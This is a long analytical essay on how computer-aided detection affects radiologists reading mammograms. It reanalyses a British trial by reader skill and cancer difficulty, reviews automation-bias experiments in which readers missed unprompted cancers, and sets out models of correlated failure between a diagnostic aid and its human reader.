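Deviance measures how badly the model fits the observed decisions, and a lower AIC is better. An extra term therefore has to improve the fit by more than a fixed penalty. The procedure ran once on the decisions without CAD and once on those with it, and produced two different formulas:

without CAD: logit(p) = a₀ + a₁d′ + a₃d′³ + a₅s′² + a₇d′s′

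with CAD: logit(p) = b₀ + b₁d′ + b₇d′s′ + b₉d′s′²

where p is the probability of recall and logit(p) is log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The estimated effect of CAD, which the paper calls its impact, is the difference between the two probabilities:

impact(d, s) = p with CAD − p without CAD

Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the impact of CAD for all combinations of reader ability and cancer difficulty. An impact of −0.10 means that a reader of that ability would recall cancers of that difficulty 10 percentage points less often with CAD. The impact was positive for readers of moderate ability on fairly easy cancers and negative for the most discriminating readers, particularly on cancers of medium difficulty.

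The plot needs some caution because the two formulas contain different terms. When half the readers miss a cancer, d′ is zero and only the constant remains in the "with CAD" formula, which then gives every reader the same 51% chance of recalling the cancer. The other formula keeps a term for ability and gives the most discriminating reader a 73.5% chance. This gap of 22.5 points is the largest loss estimated across all cancers, and part of it may come from which terms the procedure kept.

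Povyakalo and colleagues checked for problems of this kind. They modelled aided and hindered decisions directly, and also fitted a model that kept all the terms up to the third power. Both gave much the same pattern. Tests of overall fit found no significant mismatch between either formula and the data.

### The size of the gain and the loss

To check the models against the raw decisions, Povyakalo and colleagues used the plot to split readers at a discriminating ability of 0.65 and cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. This gave 44 less discriminating readers and 6 highly discriminating readers, and 45 easier cancers and 15 harder cancers. The software had also failed to prompt most of the harder cancers correctly.

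| Readers | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | Recalled 1,776 of 1,977 (90%) without CAD; **gained 1.6 points with it** | Recalled 193 of 659 (29%) without CAD |
| 6 most discriminating | Recalled 248 of 269 (92%) without CAD | Recalled 36 of 89 (40%) without CAD; **lost 14.5 points with it** |

The gain of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8) amounts to about 32 more correct recalls out of 1,977 decisions, or less than one per reader. The loss of 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7) amounts to about 13 fewer correct recalls out of 89 decisions, or roughly two per reader. With prompts, the six readers found about 26% of the harder cancers, down from 40% and below the share the other 44 readers found without prompts.

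The paper doesn't report the change for either of the other two groups of decisions, but those changes must have roughly cancelled out, because a gain of 32 and a loss of 13 make a net gain of 19, and the net gain over the whole trial was 18. The schematic summary in the handbook chapter shows no significant effect on skilled readers' decisions about easy cancers or on less skilled readers' decisions about hard ones.

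The harm to the six readers may be real, but it is not needed to explain why the trial found no average effect. If CAD had caused the 32 extra recalls and no losses, average sensitivity would have risen by about one percentage point, which would probably still not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore overstate the role of the loss when they conclude that the trial found no average effect because gains and losses cancelled.

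The six highly discriminating readers were not much better than the others at finding cancer. Without CAD, they recalled 79% of all the cancers, compared with 75% for the others. Discriminating ability is the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so most of their advantage must have come from recalling fewer healthy women.

### How strong is the evidence for the loss?

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose both cut-offs after looking at the plot. The plot and the raw data come from the same decisions, so cut-offs drawn around the region with the largest estimated loss will also enclose a large loss in the raw data. The published intervals do not account for this choice. A slightly lower cut-off would also have nearly tripled the group of six, because about ten more readers had a discriminating ability between 0.60 and 0.65.

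Regression to the mean may also explain some of the six readers' loss, because they were selected for scoring well without CAD and those same scores were the baseline. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity without CAD (p = 0.08). If selecting readers for discriminating ability does not also select for high sensitivity, they argue, luck did little to raise the readers' baseline sensitivity.

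This reply is not very convincing, because a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers is compatible with a moderate correlation. Sensitivity is also one of the two parts of discriminating ability, so a reader who recalls a few extra cancers by chance moves up the ranking.

The trial's repeat readings allow a rough estimate of the problem. Readers changed their decision between conditions for 14% of cancers and 18% of healthy women. If all those changes were chance, luck would account for about a third of the variance in discriminating ability between readers. If that luck is divided among the cancers according to how much readers varied on each, it would account for about five of the 36 correct recalls of harder cancers made by the six readers. They would be expected to lose those five on a second reading even if CAD had no effect.

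That leaves a loss of about eight recalls, or 9 percentage points. If the interval stays as wide as before, it runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 2, which includes zero. This calculation is crude and probably overestimates the role of luck, since CAD must have caused some of the changes. Luck seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, but it could explain enough to make the remainder uncertain.

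### Losses on cancers that CAD had prompted

When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted separate models for cancers with and without a correct prompt, the largest loss with CAD was on correctly prompted cancers. For a reader with a discriminating ability of 0.758 and a cancer that 46% of readers missed, the estimated chance of recall fell from 70.5% to 27.7%. The largest loss on cancers without a correct prompt was 16 points. The pattern should be the reverse if readers did worse on hard cancers because CAD failed to mark those cancers and the missing prompt reassured them.

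The 43-point fall may be unreliable, because 0.758 is the very top of the range, where there was only one reader. Curves of this kind are often unreliable at the edges of the data, and the estimates for the weakest reader, at the opposite edge, suggest that this happened here. That reader's estimated chance of recall with CAD rose by 27 points on easy interval cancers and fell by 30 on easy screen-detected cancers. There is no obvious reason why the same prompts should have opposite effects on cancers of similar difficulty. When the researchers checked the raw decisions in groups, they found no significant effect for correctly prompted or incorrectly prompted cancers separately. They did find a loss of 12 points among the six readers on interval cancers, with an interval of 1 to 22.

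Alberdi and colleagues suggest in the handbook chapter that a correct prompt surrounded by several obviously false ones could do harm, because the reader may dismiss an area that would otherwise have seemed suspicious. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* describes a University of Chicago study in which eight radiologists graded 300 cases, 66 of them with cancer, before and after seeing CAD output. They rejected 70% of the correct prompts, and were twice as likely to do so when a cancer was visible in both views of the breast but CAD had marked only one.

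That finding explains why correct prompts help less than they could, but not why readers would do worse with CAD than without it. A reader who dismisses a prompt on a cancer they would have missed anyway is no worse off. The six readers in the British trial, however, appear to have not recalled cancers with CAD that they had recalled without it.

### Why the original trial saw no difference between readers

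Taylor and colleagues found that able and less able readers responded alike, which can be reconciled with the reanalysis if the loss affected only the harder cancers. Suppose the six readers lost 13 recalls on those and did not change on the easier ones. Over all 60 cancers, their sensitivity would have fallen by about 3.6 percentage points, while the other 44 readers' would have risen by about 1.2. With only six people in one group, a gap of that size is easy to miss, and a broader definition of "able" would have made it smaller.

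The difference only becomes clear after dividing the data twice, by reader and by cancer. There are many ways to divide 50 readers and 60 cancers, and some will show large differences by chance.

### Which part of the image did readers react to?

The trial counted every recall of a woman with cancer as correct, even if the reader was reacting to a harmless area. If CAD changed how often that happened, that change could explain part of the gains and losses described so far.

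Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore went back to the trial's paper forms for their 2008 analysis. Readers had marked suspicious areas on each form's small drawing of the mammograms and rated them from 1 to 5. For each cancer, a member of the team traced the software's prompts and an expert's outline of the tumour onto a transparent sheet, laid it over every form, and recorded which marks coincided. The forms for one cancer were missing, and all 50 readers had recalled another 14 cancers in both conditions, so the analysis concentrated on the remaining 45.

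Among those 45 cancers, there were 2,142 pairs of decisions with complete forms:

| Reader's decision | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled because of the cancer | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Recalled because of something else | 196 | 196 |
| Did not recall | 704 | 692 |

About 13.5% of the recalls were for the wrong area. Including the 14 obvious cancers would lower this to about 9%, if readers recalled all of those for the right area. Further tests might still find the cancer in a woman recalled for the wrong area, but these recalls are a poor measure of whether a reader or a prompt found the cancer.

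CAD did not change the number of wrong-area recalls, so extra recalls for false prompts cannot have hidden a change in real detections in the trial's average result. Individual decisions were much less stable than the totals. Only 78 reader-cancer pairs were wrong-area recalls both with and without CAD. In about 35% of cases where a reader recalled a woman for the wrong area in one condition, the same reader did not recall her at all in the other.

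This instability matters for the six most discriminating readers, who recalled only 36 harder cancers without CAD. Some of those recalls may have been for harmless areas. If so, some of the 13 recalls they lost with CAD were lucky ones, not cancers they had seen. The published totals do not separate these readers, so it is impossible to tell how many.

The 45 cancers contained 82 cancerous areas, because some tumours showed up in more than one place or view. CAD had correctly prompted 48 of them. With CAD, readers judged these 48 areas suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often, and the 34 unprompted areas 3.7 points less often. The gain was barely statistically significant, while the loss was clearer. Readers using CAD were also 4.7 points less likely to mark the unprompted areas at all.

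Averaged over all 82 areas, the change was −0.4 points, which was not significant. As in the invented clinics earlier, the average depends on the case mix, but these figures are real. At these rates, the gain and loss would cancel if the software correctly prompted about 65% of the cancerous areas, and it prompted 59%. Unlike in the division by reader skill, helpful and harmful effects of similar size do offset each other here.

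Readers were also 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless area suspicious when they could see a false prompt there. This did not produce more recalls for the wrong area, which is a little surprising. Perhaps the readers became less suspicious of harmless areas without prompts, though the published figures do not show this.

### The same readers, measured differently

The 2008 analysis repeated the regression on reader skill and difficulty, this time for correctly prompted areas. To account for luck, it averaged each reader's ability and each area's difficulty over the readings with and without CAD, so a reader who had been lucky without CAD was no more likely to count as highly skilled than one who had been lucky with it.

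The pattern across readers remained. Readers with a discriminating ability below 0.60, more than two thirds of the sample, missed fewer prompted areas with CAD, by up to about 10 percentage points. The top 10 to 20%, or five to ten readers, missed more with CAD, mainly areas that about half the readers missed. This is better evidence that skilled readers did worse with CAD than the reply about correlation, because regression to the mean should no longer bias the comparison toward either condition.

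The pattern across difficulty was less consistent. The weaker readers now gained mainly on areas of moderate difficulty, and there was a significant loss on the easiest ones. Part of the discrepancy may come from analysing areas instead of whole cancers. A reader can miss one area of a tumour and still recall the woman because of another, so an area can be hard even when the cancer as a whole is easy. The two analyses agree more about which readers did worse with prompts than about which cancers they did worse on.

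The analyses also use the same 50 readers, the same software and almost the same cancers, so the 2008 analysis checks the method but is not a replication. In a study that the handbook chapter cites, Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. With CAD, the radiologists did better on visible cancers that it prompted and worse on visible cancers that it did not. This supports the claim that missing prompts make readers do worse, using a separate group of readers, but it does not support the claim that the most skilled readers are harmed most.

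Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD* reports that in a later study by Cole and colleagues, radiologists' average area under the curve was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with either of two systems, but more than a quarter of them improved in sensitivity. The study is sometimes read as showing that CAD helps certain people, but this result alone doesn't show that, since some readers would improve by chance. A stronger test would identify the most skilled readers on one set of mammograms, fix the cut-offs, and then measure how CAD affects the same people on another set.

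## What happens to a reader when the aid is wrong?

In the British trial, CAD failed to prompt about 16 of the 60 cancers, which is too few errors to show well how wrong advice affects readers. Other experiments either used a test set full of cancers that CAD had missed or changed the prompts on a fixed set of images. In both, readers found fewer of the cancers that had no prompt. It is less clear why they missed them, or whether wrong advice does more harm on harder cases.

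### A test set in which CAD missed most of the cancers

For their 2004 experiment, Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 cases from the manufacturer's collection, 30 of them cancers. CAD had prompted 10 of the cancers correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong places on 11, and placed none on the other 9. To make the set look like another batch from the trial, the researchers kept the number of correctly prompted cancers close to that in the earlier sets and did not tell the readers that CAD would miss far more cancers than before. All 20 readers had taken part in the trial, and they saw every case with CAD.

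The disguise seems to have worked. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five thought the prompts were more useful than in the trial, because fewer of them were distracting.

On average, these readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. This result surprised Alberdi and colleagues, who had not planned a comparison group, so they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. The second group recalled 68%. After the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram, the averages were 61% with CAD and 73% without. For cancers with no prompts at all, the averages were 33% with CAD and 54% without.

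That last comparison depends on only five cancers, because the other four unprompted cancers were among the six invisible ones. One of the five accounts for 16 of the CAD group's roughly 33 recalls of these cancers. The difference was highly statistically significant, but five cancers are too few to represent unprompted cancers in general.

The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, although 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. More worryingly, the CAD group also did worse on the cancers that CAD had prompted correctly, recalling 81% of them, compared with 90% in the group without CAD. This difference was not statistically significant, but missing prompts can't explain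 it. The CAD group also recalled fewer healthy women, so these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

A rough calculation can show how much of the loss such reluctance would explain. Suppose that both groups see equally well, but the CAD group needs an image to look more suspicious before recalling the woman. In the standard signal-detection model, suspicion follows one bell curve for healthy women and another of the same width, further up the scale, for women with cancer. Then

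z(recall rate with CAD) = z(recall rate without CAD) − shift

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The readers recalled about 12% of healthy women without CAD and 7% with it, according to the paper's breakdown by type of case, which implies a shift of about 0.34. The last column applies that shift to the cancers.

| Cancers, including the invisible ones | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Expected with CAD from reluctance alone |
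|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt (10) | 90% | 81% | 83% |
| Prompts only in the wrong places (11) | 66% | 53% | 53% |
| No prompts (9) | 46% | 21% | 33% |

Reluctance alone reproduces the first two rows almost exactly, but leaves 12 percentage points of the loss on unprompted cancers unexplained. (The paper's text gives slightly different overall figures for healthy women, which imply a smaller shift and leave 17 points unexplained.) This unexplained loss is better evidence of harm from CAD's errors than the overall gap between the groups. CAD may also have caused the reluctance, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

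A conference abstract about the same experiment, *Automation bias in medical decision making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), gives a much larger difference for unprompted cancers, 46% against 88%. In the full paper, 46% is the unaided readers' score for unprompted cancers and 88% is their score for unprompted healthy women, so the difference in the abstract probably comes from mixing up two columns.

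### Different prompts on the same images

Taplin and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal groups by having the same radiologists read every mammogram with and without CAD, six months apart. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives their figures for cancers that appeared within a year. Overall sensitivity was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. With CAD, sensitivity barely rose for the cancers it marked, from 82.7% to 83.1%, but fell by about seven points for visible cancers it left unmarked, from 37.4% to 30.1%.

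The unmarked cancers were also much harder for people to find without any aid, so the study can't show whether the missing prompts alone caused the loss or whether the cancers also had to be hard to find. Testing this requires showing readers the same images with different prompts.

In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read 120 cases under five conditions. The cases contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). One condition had no computer prompts. In the other four, prompts marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image.

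The most accurate prompts improved the radiologists' performance compared with no prompts, and performance fell as the prompts became less accurate. Less accurate prompts also led radiologists to miss more in unprompted areas. The trends were the same for all seven radiologists. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues cites this study and a later paper by Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (2004), for the conclusion that poor combinations of missed cancers and false prompts could make radiologists perform worse in both prompted and unprompted areas.

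*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes one radiologist who ignored every prompted area and reported only what lay outside them. This reader found 76% of the abnormalities when no prompts were shown, but between 43% and 60% of the unprompted ones when prompts appeared elsewhere on the images. Part of the gap may be because the unprompted abnormalities were harder. But the reader also found fewer of them when false prompts rose from 0.5 to 2 per image. Difficulty is unlikely to explain that drop, because extra false prompts should not change which abnormalities lack a prompt.

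### Why would readers miss more?

One possibility is that readers stop looking sooner because they expect the software to point out anything important. The handbook chapter describes laboratory simulations in which students monitored flight instruments with an automated aid. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that every other instrument was completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the other instruments contradicted it. Readers of mammograms have no completely reliable instruments and can check the software only against the images.

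A shorter search should matter most for tumours of intermediate difficulty. Suppose a reader comes across a given tumour at a steady rate r during a search of length t, so that

P(found) = 1 − e^(−rt)

If the reader cuts the search time by a fifth, the chance of finding an obvious tumour (rt = 4) falls from 98% to 96%. For a harder one (rt = 1) it falls from 63% to 55%, and for a nearly invisible one (rt = 0.1) it falls from 10% to 8%. In the reanalysis of the British trial, skilled readers' largest losses were likewise on cancers of medium difficulty, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

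Readers may instead see the abnormality, be unsure about it, and take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. They would then be using CAD to interpret findings, not just to locate them. This could change decisions only about ambiguous findings, because readers don't need reassurance about a clearly harmless spot and wouldn't accept it about an obvious tumour.

The British trial offers some support for this. Readers could choose "recall", "no recall", or two options in between that called for discussion. When a reader without CAD had chosen an in-between option for a healthy woman, the decision with CAD tended to be closer to "no recall". Decisions for women with cancer showed no such systematic change. This is weak evidence, though, because an uncertain reader may well drift towards the usual answer on a second reading, with or without CAD.

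Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that expecting advice could change how readers decide. A reader might normally recall a woman because of a doubtful shadow. Knowing that prompts are coming, the reader may feel safe provisionally marking the case "no recall" and relying on CAD to flag the shadow if it matters. If no prompt appears, the provisional decision stands. The reader has followed the official procedure, because they never reversed a recall for lack of a prompt, but the missing prompt has in effect determined the outcome. This shift would again affect mainly borderline cases, and it would produce the general reluctance to recall that appeared in the 2004 experiment.

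False prompts might do harm in a simpler way, by using up time and attention. Alberdi and colleagues argue that when most prompts are false, the absence of prompts is more informative than their presence. This is true only because each prompt is then less informative. The absence of a prompt does not become more reassuring when the software marks more healthy areas. The loss that Poller and colleagues saw when they added false prompts therefore fits distraction or a shorter search better than reassurance.

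Recording readers' decisions before and after the prompts appear helps separate these explanations. A shifted threshold will already show up in the early decisions if researchers compare them with those of readers who expect no aid. Reassurance will show up later, when readers change "recall" to "no recall" after seeing no prompt. Eye tracking can also distinguish readers who search less, and so leave parts of the image unexamined, from those who look at a tumour but dismiss it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* lists suitable measures, such as the length of the gaze path and the time spent on the target, but notes that few studies have used them to assess CAD displays.

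Another way is to remove the ambiguity. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the researchers pasted cancers into normal mammograms and made sure each was clearly distinguishable to anyone looking straight at it. A miss in such an experiment is probably a failure of search.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents said they changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, their reasons were split fairly evenly between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. People can be wrong about their own reasoning, but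 these answers suggest that more than one mechanism is involved.

### When it makes sense to rely on silence

Figures from the British trial give a rough idea of how much a missing prompt should reassure a reader. CAD placed no prompts on about 5 of the 60 cancers and on 21 of the 120 healthy women. By Bayes' rule,

odds of cancer after silence = odds before × (share of cancers without prompts ÷ share of healthy cases without prompts)

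The fraction is about 0.08 ÷ 0.175, or a little under half. If CAD performed the same way in ordinary screening, a woman with no prompts would have about a 4 in 1,000 chance of cancer instead of 9 in 1,000.

A hypothetical reader recalls women when the chance of cancer is above 3%. A faint shadow suggests a 4% chance. If CAD does not mark it, the chance falls to about 2%, and the reader does not recall the woman. A star-shaped mass suggests a 60% chance. Without a CAD mark, that falls to about 42%, and the reader still recalls her. If the estimates are right, both decisions are sensible under the reader's rule.

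The estimate for the faint shadow is probably wrong, though, because the fraction it relies on is an average over all cancers, most of them easier to detect. CAD tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. It may be nearly as likely to leave a faint cancer unmarked as a harmless shadow, in which case the absence of a mark should hardly change the reader's mind.

That makes it hard to say what readers should do. Alberdi and colleagues point out that ignoring silence altogether would discard useful evidence, and that readers may be unable to ignore it because their reaction may be involuntary.

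### Experiments with wrong AI output

Some experiments with present-day AI have mainly tested the opposite error, in which the software marks something that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that half contained a false alarm. They first showed the radiologists five correct examples to build trust in the software, and told them to look at its marks before the original images.

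The radiologists rated each artery segment from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present). The three least experienced gave the falsely marked segments a rating of 1 in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. With AI, they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these findings, up from 9 without it. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the number of 1 ratings fell from 18 to 14 with AI, which could be chance. For the three most experienced, it was 19 both with and without AI.

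Most of the ratings that rose with AI had been confident ratings of 1 without it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that wrong advice mainly sways people who are unsure. Most of the increases would probably have started at 1 anyway, because 56 of the 90 unaided ratings of these segments were 1 and a rating of 1 can only stay the same or rise.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Their results raise some concern, because many of the radiologists trusted the software to have high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. Average reading time also fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. The faster reading did no visible harm in this study, where the software had found the aneurysms and readers' sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%.

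*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a similar effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice.

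In both experiments, the least experienced readers were the most vulnerable, but in the British trial the most skilled readers' performance appeared to suffer most. The type of error may explain the difference. Anyone can believe a false alarm, but novices have less knowledge to reject it with. A missing prompt can only make readers miss cancers they would otherwise have found, and skilled readers find more of the cancers in hard cases. In a study of spelling and grammar software cited in the handbook chapter, errors that the software failed to flag also harmed skilled users' performance more than that of less skilled users.

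### Does the harm grow with difficulty?

None of these AI experiments grouped the cases with wrong advice by how often unaided readers misread them, so the evidence is indirect. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Because participants had already answered before they saw the feedback, the drop must come mostly from people changing their answers, not from a shorter first search.

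The students' accuracy on X-rays that showed disease or injury fell by 3.4 points after feedback, even though the AI helped them overall. In the study of children's ankle X-rays, abnormal X-rays were harder to read, so the drop could mean that AI does more harm on hard cases. But the figure covers both right and wrong feedback, and the AI may have been wrong more often about abnormal X-rays.

Research outside medicine offers similar but inconclusive evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Hard medical cases usually take more effort to check, but that differs from extra work in a labelling task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that difficult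 prediction tasks can increase automation bias. It also found weaker evidence of this bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task similar to their real work.

Asking readers how hard a case felt won't answer the question either, because wrong advice can apparently make a case feel harder. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians rated the cases that an AI got wrong as harder when they could see its predictions than when they couldn't. A proper test would measure difficulty with a separate panel of unaided readers, then randomly show other readers right advice, wrong advice or no advice on the same cases.

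Testing how readers respond to wrong advice would measure only part of the aid's disadvantage on hard cases. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors read chest X-rays first without software and then with it. With the software, they corrected 74% of their misses when the lesion was distinct, but only 55% when it was obscure. The software had found 42 of the 45 distinct lesions but only 10 of the 20 obscure ones, which is a simpler explanation for the difference than the possibility that doctors distrusted correct marks on obscure lesions.

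## Why do an aid's errors fall on cases people also find hard?

The CAD software in the British trial had the same weakness as the chest X-ray software. Povyakalo and colleagues report that CAD correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 harder ones (27%). Without CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers had similar recall rates, 90% for the easier cancers and 29% for the harder ones. So the software was about as likely as these readers to miss the cancers on which they most needed help.

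The method does not guarantee this result, because the readers' decisions alone determined which cancers counted as harder. The pattern also appears when difficulty is measured by the decisions of other people, the original screening readers. CAD correctly prompted 36 of the 40 cancers they had found (90%), but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers they had missed (45%).

One of these sets of counts gives 41 correctly prompted cancers and the other gives 45, and the paper does not explain the difference. This hardly affects the argument, because even if all four disputed cancers were harder ones that CAD had prompted, its success rate on the harder cancers would rise only to 53%.

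### The chance that both fail

Software engineers faced this problem before radiologists did. To make critical systems safer, they had separate teams each write a version of the same program, hoping the versions would not fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, report that this improves reliability, but that nobody can safely assume the versions fail independently.

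*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out Eckhardt and Lee's model, which explains why separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it, so two programs written without contact both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Suppose each program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 2% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on an average of 1% of inputs. If their failures were statistically independent, both would fail on 1 input in 10,000, but in this model both fail on 1 in 200.

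Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs built in different ways, so that an input could be hard for one and easy for another. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to CAD and its reader:

P(both miss) = P(aid misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the aid and the reader tend to miss the same cancers, zero if their errors are independent, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly.

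The trial's figures for the less discriminating readers show how much this matters. CAD missed 0.178 of the easier cancers and 0.733 of the harder ones, or 0.317 overall. The readers missed 0.102 and 0.707, or 0.253 overall. Three quarters of the cancers were easier ones, so

both miss, if errors were independent = 0.317 × 0.253 ≈ 0.08

both miss, by class = 0.75 × 0.178 × 0.102 + 0.25 × 0.733 × 0.707 ≈ 0.14

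The covariance is the difference, about 0.06. The raw decisions of all 50 readers give nearly the same value. CAD had not correctly prompted the cancer in 427 of their 741 unaided misses, so both failed in 14% of all decisions. If the errors were independent, CAD would have prompted roughly 70% of the cancers that readers missed, but it prompted only 42%.

Strigini and colleagues point out that an algorithm that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it were much worse at most others. A CAD system with the two miss rates swapped would miss 73% of the easier cancers and 18% of the harder ones. It would miss 59% of all cancers, nearly twice as many as the real system, and would do very badly in a test of the software alone. Yet only about 9% of cancers would be missed by both the software and the reader, compared with 14% for the real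 system.

### When the reader has seen the output

The covariance formula measures only the opportunity that an aid offers. It assumes that a correct prompt always leads to a recall and that a missing one never does any harm. Strigini and colleagues began with a more realistic version of the official procedure, in which the reader must notice the cancer or CAD must mark it, and the reader must then judge it correctly. They gave this up because nobody can observe noticing and judging separately, and because readers may judge a spot differently depending on whether they or CAD found it.

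Their alternative makes no assumption about how the reader uses the output. For a cancer of type x, let

- a(x) be the chance that the aid misses it
- s(x) be the chance that the reader misses it when the aid succeeds
- f(x) be the chance that the reader misses it when the aid fails

The aid either succeeds or fails, so

P(reader misses x) = [1 − a(x)] × s(x) + a(x) × f(x)

Rearranging gives

P(reader misses x) = s(x) + a(x) × t(x), where t(x) = f(x) − s(x)

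The index t(x) is how much more often the reader fails when the aid fails. Averaged over all the cancers in a clinic, the formula becomes

P(reader misses) = average s + average a × average t + covariance of a and t

This covariance differs slightly from the earlier one. It is high when the aid tends to fail on the types of cancer where its failure is associated with the largest rise in the reader's misses.

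Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but, they think, realistic numbers.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Aid misses (a) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader misses when aid succeeds (s) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader misses when aid fails (f) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Difference (t) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

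In the field, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. If the designers make the aid ten times more reliable on easy cancers, the miss rate falls only to 18.7%. If they do the same for difficult cancers, it falls to 17.1%, although difficult cancers are a tenth of the total.

Per 1,000 cancers, improving the aid on easy cancers prevents about 57 misses by the aid but 2 by the reader. Improving it on difficult cancers prevents 37 misses by the aid and 18 by the reader. An engineer who judged the aid alone would choose the first improvement, even though the second prevents more misses by the reader.

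Even with a perfect aid, the reader in this example would miss 16.6% of cancers, because the reader fails on some cancers that the aid has marked. Only changing how readers judge those marks could lower that figure. The trial contains twice the share of difficult cancers, so the improvement on those cancers looks twice as large there, lowering the miss rate from 23.5% to 19.8%.

These predictions hold t fixed as the aid improves, but readers might become less careful in response. Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers would notice the improvement, because cancers are rare in screening and the aid misses few of them.

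### A high t does not prove influence

A positive t may reflect only a mixture of easy and hard cases, rather than an effect of the aid's failure on the reader. Suppose a class contains 50 clear cancers, which the aid and the reader each miss 10% of the time, and 50 faint ones, which each misses 90% of the time. Even if the reader never looks at the aid's output, the reader misses 82% of the cancers that the aid misses and 18% of those it finds, so t, the difference between these rates, is 0.64.

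In the British trial, for example, readers working without CAD missed about 15% of the cancers that CAD would have prompted correctly and between 45% and 57% of the others, depending on which count of prompts is right. That makes t at least 0.3, although these readers saw no prompts. Experiments that vary the prompts on identical images are less open to this problem.

A low t does not prove safety either. Strigini and colleagues note that t would be zero if readers distrusted the software so much that they ignored its output. The software could still distract them and make them do worse than they would without it.

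### Why the same cases?

The simplest cause is that some images show little sign of disease. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, tested a commercial AI product on X-rays of 197 hip fractures in which the bone had barely shifted. Radiologists missed 15 and the AI missed 2, both among those 15. One of the two was visible only on a CT scan, so better software could not have found it on the X-ray.

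In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists review the screening images of 46 Norwegian interval cancers. The images were taken with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, and the radiologists knew where each tumour was. An AI system marked the right place in 5 of the 8 cancers that the radiologists now thought obvious and 10 of the 19 with less definite signs, but only 1 of the 19 in which they could see nothing worth a recall.

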